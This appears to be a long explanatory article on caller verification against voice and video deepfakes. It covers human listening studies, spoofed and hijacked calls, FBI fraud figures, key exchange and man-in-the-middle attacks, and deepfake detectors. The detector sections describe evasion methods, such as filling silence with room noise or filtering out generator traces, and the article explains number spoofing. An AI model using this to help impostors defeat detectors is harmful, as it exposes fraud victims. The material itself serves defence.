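# Verifying who is calling when voices and faces can be cloned

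## How callers are impersonated and what a defence must prove

Caller verification means establishing who is at the other end of a voice or video call. For most of the telephone's history, people did this by ear. A father knew his daughter's voice when she rang home, so she did not have to prove who she was. Her voice served as authentication, which is evidence that someone is who they claim to be. Some banks made the practice formal by authorising transfers over a voice call. In offices it stayed informal, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of an employee who follows instructions because he recognised his boss on the phone.

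That evidence has become easy to forge. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. In typical cloning software, an encoder converts a recording of the target into numbers that capture the character of the voice. A decoder then uses those numbers to produce new speech in that voice, from either typed text or a recording of someone else talking. When the software runs fast enough for an impostor to hold a conversation, the result is called a live deepfake, a term that also covers a copied face on a video call.

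Engineers have developed three kinds of defence. Detection software looks for traces of synthesis in the sound or picture. Signing schemes attach a cryptographic record of origin to a recording. Cryptographic keys on the callers' devices let one phone authenticate another, whatever the voice sounds like. All three take over a judgement that people used to make unaided, so the need for them depends on how well people can still tell whether a caller is genuine.

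### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two recorded answers each, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers cloning from $5 a month. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips were of the same person. Nobody had told the listeners that some voices were artificial, so they were in roughly the same position as someone answering the phone. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of genuine clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a genuine clip with a clone of that speaker, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

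A second group of 300 listeners did know that some clips were artificial, and judged them one at a time. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips made the task easier, but most clips lasted only a few seconds.

Cloning looks weaker in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger experiment that collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker from different occasions and 26% for real recordings of two different speakers. The clone did only ten percentage points worse than the person's own voice on another day, so listeners who rejected every voice that sounded slightly off would also reject many real people. The choice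 of recordings probably explains most of the difference from Barrington's results. Her speakers recorded all their clips through one web application, whereas Tang and Groh cut theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, and a voice changes with the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood.

People may already be growing more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a clip and call it real or fake, this time with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%, but players caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, which fraudsters can rent most easily. The players chose to take part and knew they were listening for fakes, so the exact numbers will not carry over to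 ordinary phone calls. As an illustration, if one call in a thousand were a clone, listeners with these error rates would flag about 360 of the thousand calls, and probably at most one of those would be fake.

Other studies report similar accuracy. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve listening studies, a large share of which report accuracies between 60% and 80%. An earlier meta-analysis put average accuracy for audio at 62%, though *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on eight effect sizes and has a wide confidence interval. Listeners did much worse in a small test reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), in which 22 people sorted 16 clips of scripted scam calls into human and artificial and got 37.5% right, which is below chance. The artificial voices were stock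 ones, not copies of anyone the listeners knew, so the test does not show how well people can detect a clone of a familiar voice.

Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players saw the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and stopped improving at around twenty. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their answers. Mild distraction seems to do little harm. When Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, accuracy did not generally fall, but that task is much less distracting than hearing that one's son is in jail.

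Results for faces vary more. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues summarise found that people do no better than chance at telling real portraits from generated ones. For video, accuracy ranged from slightly above chance to 80% or more for political speeches. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 viewers judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named. They were right 81% of the time overall and 73% on fakes. The clips were prerecorded, so viewers could not speak to the person in them.

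### Whether knowing the person helps

Most of these listeners were judging strangers. In Tang and Groh's data, 78% of judgements came from people who did not name the speaker correctly. A parent has heard their child's voice for years, and earlier research on natural speech shows that people match familiar voices better than unfamiliar ones. It is much less clear whether this advantage holds for cloned voices, and the evidence is limited.

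Some of the evidence suggests that people notice a difference when a friend's voice is cloned. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 of these people rated the results. They found clones of their own and their friend's voice less trustworthy than the recordings, or at best equally trustworthy. A comparison group of 47 strangers tended to prefer the clones. But these ratings don't show that listeners can detect a clone, and someone who finds a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy on a bad line may still believe it is the friend.

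The tests that did ask listeners to detect clones had discouraging results. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a clone of a university professor they knew and identified it correctly in 37% of cases. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family* describes preliminary work with 120 listeners, whose accuracy on artificial clips was about 73% for a moderately known internet presenter and 63% for Donald Trump. Hope McVean, who ran that study, suspects that listeners judge a well-known voice by their opinions of the person. One listener decided a clip was genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". The two celebrities differ in many ways besides fame, so the comparison is only weak evidence that fame makes a clone harder to detect.

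Only one of these experiments closely resembles a real impersonation call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one member's voice, and called the other from what appeared to be the first member's number. The researchers judged the combination highly persuasive in getting people to comply with the request. The study had only 14 participants and based its analysis on interviews, so it cannot establish a success rate. It does show that knowing the caller was not a dependable protection and that the displayed number was part of the deception.

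### Five ways to place the call

An impostor needs a way to reach the other person as well as a voice, and that route determines what they see before anyone speaks. A defence between acquaintances mostly has to deal with five cases.

The simplest impersonation is a call from an unknown number. Nothing on the screen supports the caller's claimed identity, so the caller has to persuade through voice and story alone. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports an attack whose script suits this kind of call, because a kidnapping explains why a daughter would not be calling from her own phone. The example illustrates only the script, as the scammers may have used a different kind of number.

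In a call with a spoofed number, the impostor falsifies the caller ID so that the recipient's phone shows a number, and often a name, that the recipient trusts. The impostor has no access to the real phone, so calling the number back would normally reach its owner. The best-known example with a cloned voice is the robocall of January 2024 in which a synthetic Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people received it. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million and the carrier that transmitted them $1 million. Because the calls played a recording to strangers, they are better evidence of spoofing than of how friends are deceived. Spoofing also worked before voice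 cloning. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran mock scam calls on 3,000 university staff and students and found that a spoofed caller ID significantly raised the success rate.

A call from a taken-over account looks the same to the recipient as a call with a forged name, but it is worse because the attacker controls the friend's account, number or device, for example through a stolen password or a stolen phone. The call appears in the old conversation, below years of genuine messages, and calling back reaches the attacker. Well-documented incidents that combine a hijacked account with a cloned voice are hard to find, perhaps partly because a victim who saw the right name on the screen cannot easily learn afterwards whether the attacker forged it or took over the account.

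The fourth case is a live deepfake in a video meeting, where several participants may be fakes and the invitation may be an ordinary link. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) reports that in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined such a meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and colleagues, then sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. It is doubtful that this deepfake was strictly live. Police in Hong Kong, where the employee worked, believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage beforehand and allowed little interaction, so the largest known loss of this kind may not have required a fake that could answer questions.

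The last method is a man-in-the-middle attack on an encrypted call, in which the attacker sits between two parties and poses as each to the other. Anna and her father believe they have a private line, but each is connected to the attacker, who relays the sound. He can just listen, or he can wait until Anna reads out an account number and substitute a different one in her cloned voice.

### What the fraud figures measure

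The broadest count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public for the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds for that year and, for the first time, counts fraud involving AI separately. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, such fraud accounted for 22,364 complaints (about 2%) and more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses (about 4%). People in older age groups bore $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

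iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that "distress" scams, in which a cloned family member claims to be in trouble, account for just over $5 million, only a little more than 0.5 per cent of the AI-linked losses. Romance and confidence scams with an AI element account for over $19 million. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments, accounts for over $30 million, a figure that covers AI-written emails as well as cloned voices. The rest comes from schemes such as investment fraud with deepfaked endorsements, where the victim usually does not know the person on the screen and caller verification between friends would not have helped.

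Two things distort these numbers. Many victims never file a complaint, because they are embarrassed or see no chance of getting their money back, and this lowers every figure. Misattribution can raise or lower the AI total, because the FBI counts complaints that refer to AI and victims usually can't tell whether it was used. A man deceived by a synthetic voice may report the fraud without mentioning AI, and his loss is then left out of the total. A mother who mistook a sobbing stranger for her daughter may later conclude that the voice was cloned, and if she says so in her complaint, her loss is wrongly included. So although many losses go unreported, the $893 million is not strictly the minimum that people tend to call it.

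The $5 million is therefore weak evidence that family voice fraud is rare, though it doesn't suggest that such fraud is common. It does show that the $893 million can't be used as the amount of fraud that keys between acquaintances could prevent.

### Keys, signatures and the man in the middle

A voice is a poor credential because anyone who hears it could record and clone it. Cryptography offers credentials that a person can use without revealing them.

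Suppose Anna calls her father, Ben. Her phone holds a key pair, made up of a private key that stays on the phone and a matching public key that she can give to anyone. In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both phones know the number 33. Ben's phone sends a random number as a challenge, say 4. Anna's phone computes 4⁷, which is 16,384, divides it by 33 and sends back the remainder, 16, as a signature. Ben's phone checks the signature with the public key by computing 16³, which is 4,096, and dividing it by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the challenge.

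An impostor with a perfect copy of Anna's voice but no access to her phone could produce the 16 only by luck or by working out the private key from the public one. Anyone can work out the key on paper with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers large enough to make the calculation impractical. The challenge has to be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record an old answer and play it back.

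Ben's phone has now verified that the device at the other end holds the private key matching the public key stored under "Anna", but not that Anna is holding the device or that the stored key was hers in the first place.

A shared secret is a password or key known only to the two parties. It can be a word that Anna and Ben agreed on over dinner, or a number that their phones use to encrypt a call. Two phones can create such a number even while others listen to the line, using a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Suppose the numbers 5 and 23 are public. Anna's phone picks a private number, 6, computes 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Ben's phone does the same with its private number, 15, and sends 19. Anna's phone then raises 19 to the power 6, and Ben's raises 8 to the power 15. Each divides its result by 23 and gets the remainder 2, the shared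 secret, which neither phone has sent over the line.

The weakness is that neither phone knows who sent the number it received. Put an attacker, Mallory, on the line between them. She picks a private 3, which gives 5³ = 125 and a remainder of 10, intercepts both messages and sends 10 to each side:

| | Number sent | Number received | Resulting secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's phone | 8 | 10 | 6 |
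| Ben's phone | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Mallory, towards Anna | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Mallory, towards Ben | 10 | 19 | 5 |

Mallory uses the secret 6 to decrypt whatever Anna says, then encrypts it again with the secret 5 and passes it on to Ben. Both halves of the call are properly encrypted, and Anna and Ben hear each other's real voices. The only trace of the attack is that their phones hold different secrets when they should hold the same one.

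Signatures can prevent this tampering. If Anna's phone signs the 8 before sending it, Mallory cannot replace it with a 10 that passes the check. But this works only if Ben's phone already has Anna's true public key. If the key arrived over a line that Mallory controlled, she could have substituted her own, and every signature she made with it would pass. Getting the right key to Ben is the hard part of this approach, and more arithmetic does not solve it.

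### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is this call real?" can mean at least four things, and people can easily mistake a product that addresses one of them for a product that addresses another.

Detection software tests whether media is synthetic, which does not establish whether the caller is an impostor. People who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own voice, as Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) mention in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. A detector would correctly flag these callers' voices as synthetic, though they are not impostors. A gifted human mimic would pass. Forensic examiners' standard comparison instead assesses whether a disputed recording and a reference recording support the conclusion that the same person is speaking in both. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) explains that an entirely artificial clone can strongly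 support that conclusion. Suspecting that a voice is synthetic does not necessarily protect people either. In the survey experiment described in *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not people thought the caller was an AI.

Signed recordings are meant to establish origin by showing that a real device made the recording. But the signature would still be valid if a real camera filmed a screen playing a deepfake, or a real microphone picked up a cloned voice from a loudspeaker.

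Another question is whether the caller's key is the same as before. A phone can check this exactly, without judging sound or appearance. But the result changes when Anna buys a new phone, even though she is the same person, and it stays the same when a thief unlocks her old one.

Ben wants to know whether the caller is the person he knows. No instrument measures that directly, so he has to infer it from a key he once checked with Anna in person, from something only she could thim, or from the voice, as he always did. Even if he correctly concludes that he is hearing Anna, he can still be exposed. If Mallory only relays the call, the voice is human, the microphone is real and the woman speaking is his daughter. Of the four questions, only the one about the key can reveal that somebody else is on the line.

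## Software that judges whether a voice or face is synthetic

Detection software compares an incoming voice or face with patterns learned from genuine and generated examples. Anna does not have to install anything or exchange a key, because Ben's phone can run the software on whatever sound arrives. The software gives Ben an estimate, whereas a key would give him an exact answer. How much he can rely on the estimate depends on how often the software is wrong on real calls.

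### How a speech detector works

According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), all current speech detectors consist of a feature extractor, which turns the sound into numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a score.

The extractor is usually a large speech model already trained for general use. One of the most common, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026). It was trained to predict what belonged in gaps its developers had cut into the speech, which it could do only by representing fine details of how people talk. Such models produce several hundred numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a five-second greeting yields about 250 sets of them.

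The classifier is a smaller network that its developers train on clips labelled genuine or fake until the fakes tend to score higher. AASIST, a widely used classifier, compares the features across time and frequency and gives the whole clip one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes. At a low threshold it flags 120 genuine clips and misses 10 fakes. At a higher one it flags 50 and misses 50, and at a very high one it flags 5 and misses 300. At the middle threshold, both error rates are 5%. Researchers call this the equal error rate and use it to compare detectors by a single number. They can find that threshold only after the test, when they know which clips were fake. A phone has to use a threshold fixed in advance, and if all the scores shift up or down on calls, it will make many more errors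 than the equal error rate suggests. *ASVspoof 5* (2026) is the first evaluation in ASVspoof, the field's main series of public challenges, to examine this problem by measuring whether the scores are well calibrated.

Classifiers learn which clues to use, and those with similar error rates can depend on quite different ones. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers with the same speech model and the same data, and got equal error rates between 4.0% and 5.3%. They then traced the scores for 100 clips back to the moments that contributed most. One classifier, AASIST, responded mainly to the background and often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA depended on brief oddities in single speech sounds such as "s", and SLS depended on word endings and missing frequencies. A natural breath usually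 counted as strong evidence of a real person.

To check the finding about silence, the researchers replaced most of the information in the silent stretches with an average of genuine silence. At its old threshold, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, while CA-MHFA accepted 5.5%, hardly more than before. Nearly all of AASIST's scores had fallen below the threshold, but the fakes still scored higher than the genuine clips, so its equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

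An impostor who knows about such clues can remove them. King describes attacks as simple as adding noise to the whole clip or filling digital silence with the recorded sound of a quiet room. In a more elaborate attack, the impostor trains a filter to erase the traces that a particular speech generator leaves.

### Clones that the detector has not met

King considers new kinds of synthetic speech the hardest problem in the field. A detector learns from known fakes, and what it learns may not apply to the next generator. He cites work in which some detectors failed on speech from a generator in their own training data after researchers changed details as minor as the random seed. Singh and colleagues, who work for the detection company UncovAI, tested detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent speech generators and found that a detector that worked on one generator could fail on another. They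 report near-perfect results for their company's own product.

Such claims are hard to compare when every company picks its own test. Podonos, which evaluates voice software, therefore keeps a set of 4,524 English clips, half of them real, and does not release the labels. Its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scores each product at its default threshold, as a buyer would use it. The October 2026 results appear in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), a report by the winning company. Neural Defend's two models each made three errors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and almost no missed fakes. Thirteen of the 28 systems got at least 95% of the clips right, up from two of eight in May.

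Detectors further down the table make large, lopsided errors. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender's missed only 3.6% but flagged 53.7% of the real recordings as fake. Nine of the eleven systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%. A person who installs a detector without checking its record may therefore get almost no protection.

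The best systems can recognise current clones in good recordings. But the real half of the test is read speech from three public collections that developers often use for training, so the systems may raise more false alarms on other people's voices. The clips also did not pass through a phone network. Podonos has released versions that imitate landline and mobile calls, but no results for them had appeared by the October report.

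### What a call does to the evidence

In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested detection on speech that had passed through real call services. They took genuine English and Chinese speech from public collections and made fakes with seven text-to-speech systems and three that convert one voice into another. One computer played the clips into a call and a second recorded what arrived. They did this on Zoom, WeChat, Telegram, QQ, DingTalk, Lark and VooV. The resulting dataset has about 600 hours of audio from 307 speakers and includes an untransmitted version of every transmitted clip.

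The researchers then trained one detector, XLS-R with AASIST, on different collections and measured its equal error rate on separate clips. Some of the test clips came from speech generators and call services that were absent from the new training data.

| Training data | Untransmitted clips | Transmitted clips, average | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight existing datasets, one at a time | 30–51% | 34–49% | 34–50% |
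| New untransmitted clips | 5.4% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| New transmitted clips | 9.6% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Both | 6.1% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Both, with twins matched by phoneme | 4.8% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Detectors trained on the existing datasets were close to useless on calls. Most of them did about as badly on the untransmitted clips, so transmission cannot be the main reason. A likelier cause is that the fakes came from generators missing from their training data. The effect of transmission is clearer in the detector trained on the new untransmitted clips, whose error rate rose from 5.4% to 13.8% on calls. The rate was 6.8% on Zoom, 19.1% on Telegram and 20.4% on QQ.

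The best method compared the two versions of each clip during training. The software divided both versions into phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, then averaged the features within each phoneme and penalised any difference between the two averages. Call services distort the fine detail of a sound from moment to moment, but they have to preserve phonemes for speech to be understood, so this training steered the detector towards evidence that survives transmission.

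The resulting 5.8% error rate covers all the test clips. The average was 6.8% on transmitted clips alone, ranging from 3.8% on Zoom to 10.2% on VooV. Background noise and echo had a larger effect, raising the error rate from 3.9% for clean speech to 9.3% with coffee-shop noise and 13.4% with echo. Real calls would add the effects of cheap microphones and loudspeakers, which the experiment left out by passing the sound between computers digitally.

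Call processing causes false alarms, and it also causes missed fakes by removing traces of synthesis. Many of these traces come from the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, and they concentrate between 4 and 8 kHz, as Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*. A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, so none of that band reaches Ben's phone. Codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, also discard details that people are unlikely to miss, which can include those a detector needs.

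Genuine speech can also pick up features that resemble synthesis. Noise suppression removes the hum of a room between words and can leave the clean silence that AASIST treats as a sign of a fake. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, warn that a sensitive detector might mistake the effects of such filtering in a video meeting for manipulation. When Staněk and colleagues evened out the loudness of clips, much as automatic volume control does during a call, false alarms rose from 4–5% to 8–12%, while the share of missed fakes hardly changed. All three of their detectors also gave high scores to genuine clips that had been heavily compressed with AMR or Opus, two codecs common in mobile and internet calls.

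Neural codecs make genuine and synthetic voices even harder to tell apart. They compress speech into a short code and use a neural network to rebuild the sound at the other end. Many cloning programs produce their output with the same kind of network, so a genuine voice that has passed through a neural codec is partly machine-made. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared several codecs and found that detection errors increased as the codecs used less data. At low data rates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise, while X-Codec caused more errors on fakes. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested seven neural codecs and found that the most fragile detectors were those trained on codec-rebuilt speech as examples of fakes. King thinks neural codecs may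 replace the present ones in internet calls. Detectors that rely on traces of neural codecs would then flag ordinary conversations.

Results vary widely in recent tests on telephone-quality speech. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) tested a simple classifier that used 36 hand-designed measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test speech had gone through codecs absent from training. A version with only four measurements, all of the vocal tract's lowest resonance, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. Phone transmission affects those four measurements less, but they carry less information to begin with. *SENTRY* (2026), a system for live calls, had an error rate of 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% through a narrow telephone channel, though the two tests also used different speakers and generators.

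Neural Defend's results are far better. Selvarajan and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.14% for the company's larger model on the 680,774 recordings of the ASVspoof 5 test, with at least 99.69% accuracy in each of the test's 12 codec and telephone conditions. Compression therefore does not have to ruin detection, but it is unclear how the model would do on calls like those in RTCFake, where noise suppression, volume control, compression and lost data all affect the sound at once.

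### Faces on a video call

Detectors for synthetic faces also extract features and classify them. They may respond to blended edges, flicker between frames or mouth movement. A video call gives the software more evidence than a phone call because it can also check whether the lips match the sound. King considers audio alone harder to judge.

On a live call, some detectors could flag a real person as fake for sitting still and listening, which people do for much of a conversation. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) examined genuine videos of silent people that three detectors had wrongly flagged. The researchers gave the faces speaking movements from another clip of the same person and doubled the size of those movements. This brought 72.8% of DFD-FCG's 169 false alarms below the threshold, compared with 24.3% when the researchers only shortened and re-encoded the clips. For TALL, the figures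 were 31.8% and 2.5% of 280 false alarms. These two detectors thus rated many altered videos as more genuine than the originals. LipForensics showed almost no such effect, with 20.6% against 18.3%, so the fault is not common to all face detectors.

### Detectors in use in South Korea

Several phone companies in South Korea already analyse live calls for fraud. In February 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT asked people to use these services before the Lunar New Year, when it expected more scam calls. *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes four services. Samsung's phone app and SK Telecom's A.Dot look for signs of fraud in what the caller says. KT's Whowho and LG Uplus's ixi-O do this and also test whether the voice is synthetic. All four run on the phone itself, so the conversation does not go to a company's server for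 analysis.

For the first job, ixi-O turns speech into text and passes it to a small language model. LG Uplus trained that model on anonymised records of real scam calls from the police and the National Forensic Service, according to *Case Study* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Such software can catch a human impostor whose voice is natural. But it could miss a cloned Anna who chats harmlessly before asking a small favour, and it could flag the real Anna when she has lost her wallet and needs money.

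GSMA gives LG Uplus's own figures for its ixi-O system, a reported accuracy of 95% and about 5,500 detections a month. The 95% is for the whole system, not the cloned-voice detector alone. The monthly count is also uncertain, because another GSMA account, *LG Uplus*, says that ixi-O flagged an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month and that the cloned-voice module found over 5,500 manipulated voices within a month of its launch.

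Even an exact count of alarms would not show how many calls used cloned voices. If the module wrongly flagged 5% of genuine voices, 110,000 calls would produce 5,500 alarms even if none of them used a cloned voice. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate. The second account estimates that the module prevented losses of 290 billion won, about a third of the phone-fraud losses South Korean police recorded in 2024. That would average more than 50 million won for each of 5,500 alarms, which is believable only if nearly every alarm stopped a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded.

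### How often an alarm is right

The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how rare cloned calls are. Nobody knows the true share. If it is 1 in 10,000, a million calls include 100 clones. A detector with the best overall error rate in RTCFake, 5.8%, would catch about 94 of them if it missed 5.8% of clones and wrongly flagged the same percentage of genuine calls. It would also flag about 58,000 genuine calls, so only about 1 alarm in 620 would be right.

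If *p* is the share of cloned calls, *m* the rate of missed fakes and *f* the rate of false alarms, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Someone who receives ten calls a day would get a call from a clone about once every 2.7 years. In that time, the phone would raise around 580 false alarms, more than one every two days. Most people would probably ignore the warnings or turn them off long before the clone called.

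A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes more clones to be missed. For example, on the Podonos clips that it accepted, Corsound AI's product flagged only 1.0% of the real speech but missed 23.1% of the fakes. A better detector can improve both rates. Another option is to screen only unknown callers, as Samsung does when it analyzes calls for scam talk. The last two rows of the table assume that a tenth of all calls come from unknown numbers and that these calls include 80 of the 100 clones.

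| Per million calls, 100 of them cloned | Clones flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, 5.8% for both errors | 94 | 58,000 | 1 in 620 |
| All calls, 1.0% false alarms and 23.1% misses | 77 | 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| All calls, 0.1% false alarms and no misses | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Unknown callers only, 5.8% for both errors | 75 | 5,800 | 1 in 78 |
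| Unknown callers only, 0.1% false alarms and no misses | 80 | 100 | 4 in 9 |

Neural Defend's models achieved the rates of 0.1% and zero on the Podonos clips. If these rates held on ordinary phones, a warning would be worth taking seriously, although most warnings about calls in general would still be wrong. Screening only unknown callers helps a great deal, but it leaves unchecked the 20 clones that appear under a name the victim trusts.

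Context can change the odds even more. If the phone ran the detector only when a caller urgently asked for money, and one such call in five were cloned, four alarms in five would be right, even with error rates of 5.8%. This is a good reason to combine a voice detector with software that recognises scam talk. Even a warning that is usually wrong can be worth having if the response is easy, such as hanging up and calling Anna back.

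Software that scores every moment of a call has more chances to make a mistake when the call is long. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), two detectors processed 40 one-minute excerpts from genuine meetings. One wrongly flagged 1.7% of the seconds and the other 0.4%. At the higher rate, a detector would wrongly flag about ten seconds of a ten-minute call. An app therefore has to combine the evidence over time, but waiting gives an impostor longer to talk.

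### When a synthetic voice is honest

A detector would also flag honest callers other than people who speak through a clone of a voice they have lost. King lists other ordinary uses of synthetic speech. Call-centre workers can change their accent during a call, and people who want privacy can disguise their voice. Software can also translate someone's speech into another language while imitating their voice. If Anna used it to talk to her Spanish mother-in-law, an accurate detector would flag everything her mother-in-law heard.

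Labelling these voices as harmless is difficult because detectors usually give one verdict, real or fake. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) argues that this label mixes up where the speech came from, whether software has processed it, and where in the recording any edit lies. A restored recording comes from a person but has been processed by software, so neither label fully describes it. AUDDT, a collection of tests by Zhu and colleagues, has separate categories for real speech that software has enhanced or rebuilt. Developers can then see how a detector treats such speech, but they still have to decide whether it should raise an alarm.

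The objection will become more serious if synthetic speech spreads through ordinary calls. It already matters for the person with a restored voice, since software could warn the recipient of every call they make. Ben could tell his phone to ignore warnings about a friend who uses such a voice, but the phone would then also ignore warnings about an impostor who had cloned that voice. To apply the exception safely, the phone would need another way to recognise the friend.

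A strong argument for using detectors alongside keys is that other methods need preparation. A key protects Ben only if Anna has one and his phone can already recognize it, whereas any Android user can install KT's app and have it check callers who have never heard of it, including strangers who claim to be from a bank or the police. Detection does not require two families, two phone makers or two countries to adopt the same system, and it could help someone who receives a cloned call tomorrow. It does not solve the problem of honest synthetic voices, because a detector cannot determine why a stranger is using one.

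### Detection in the five kinds of call

Detection is easiest to justify when a call comes from an unknown number. Ben's phone has no key or past conversation to compare the call with, and false alarms would affect relatively few genuine callers.

A detector can work equally well on calls from a spoofed number, since spoofing does not change the sound, provided that it also checks calls that appear to come from saved contacts. The same is true of calls from a taken-over account, where a detector might catch a thief that a key check would miss. If he uses Anna's unlocked phone, he would pass a check of her key, but the detector might still flag his clone of her voice. A voice detector does not help if he can imitate her without software or only types messages.

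In a video meeting, the software can examine both sound and picture, whether or not the footage is live. It could therefore have caught the fake executives in the Arup case even if their video was prerecorded. Tasks designed to expose a live deepfake, by contrast, work only if the caller has to respond.

Detection is weakest against a man-in-the-middle attack, because there is no fake to detect while Mallory relays genuine voices. If she replaces an account number, the cloned part may last only a few seconds. The system in *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* misplaced the boundaries of inserted fakes by about 3.5 seconds. In the Podonos test, Reality Defender's product rejected clips shorter than 1.5 seconds, and Mallory could change the digits that matter in less time than that.

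## Signed recordings and audio watermarks

A detector has to work with whatever sound reaches Ben's phone. With signing and watermarking, the device or program that produces a recording adds evidence of its origin, and the phone checks for that evidence later. Finding it can support a much firmer conclusion than a detector's estimate. Missing evidence is harder to interpret, because an impostor will not supply any.

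### How a recording gets its credentials

*Content Credentials* is the main standard for signed recordings. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. A Content Credential is signed data, attached to a recording, that states the recording's origin and edit history.

Suppose Anna records a voice message on a phone that supports the standard. The phone computes a hash of the sound, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. It then lists statements that can include the phone's model and whether the content came from a sensor or an AI generator. The phone links these statements and the hash in a claim, signs the claim with its private key and stores everything in the file. If Anna later trims the message in an editing app, the app computes a new hash,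 records the trim, signs a second claim with its own key and keeps the first claim.

Ben's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks the signature with the public key in the file. Since anyone can put a public key in a file, the software also checks the key's certificate, which an issuer signs to vouch for the key. C2PA keeps a list of issuers it trusts. If every check succeeds, the file has not changed since a product with a recognised certificate signed it.

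The number signed in a recording's signature comes from the recording itself, so the signature can remain valid indefinitely. In a challenge during a call, by contrast, Ben's phone picks a new number for Anna's phone to sign. A lasting signature suits a newspaper archive, but an impostor could also send Ben an old message in which the real Anna asks for money, and it would pass every check unless Ben noticed the date.

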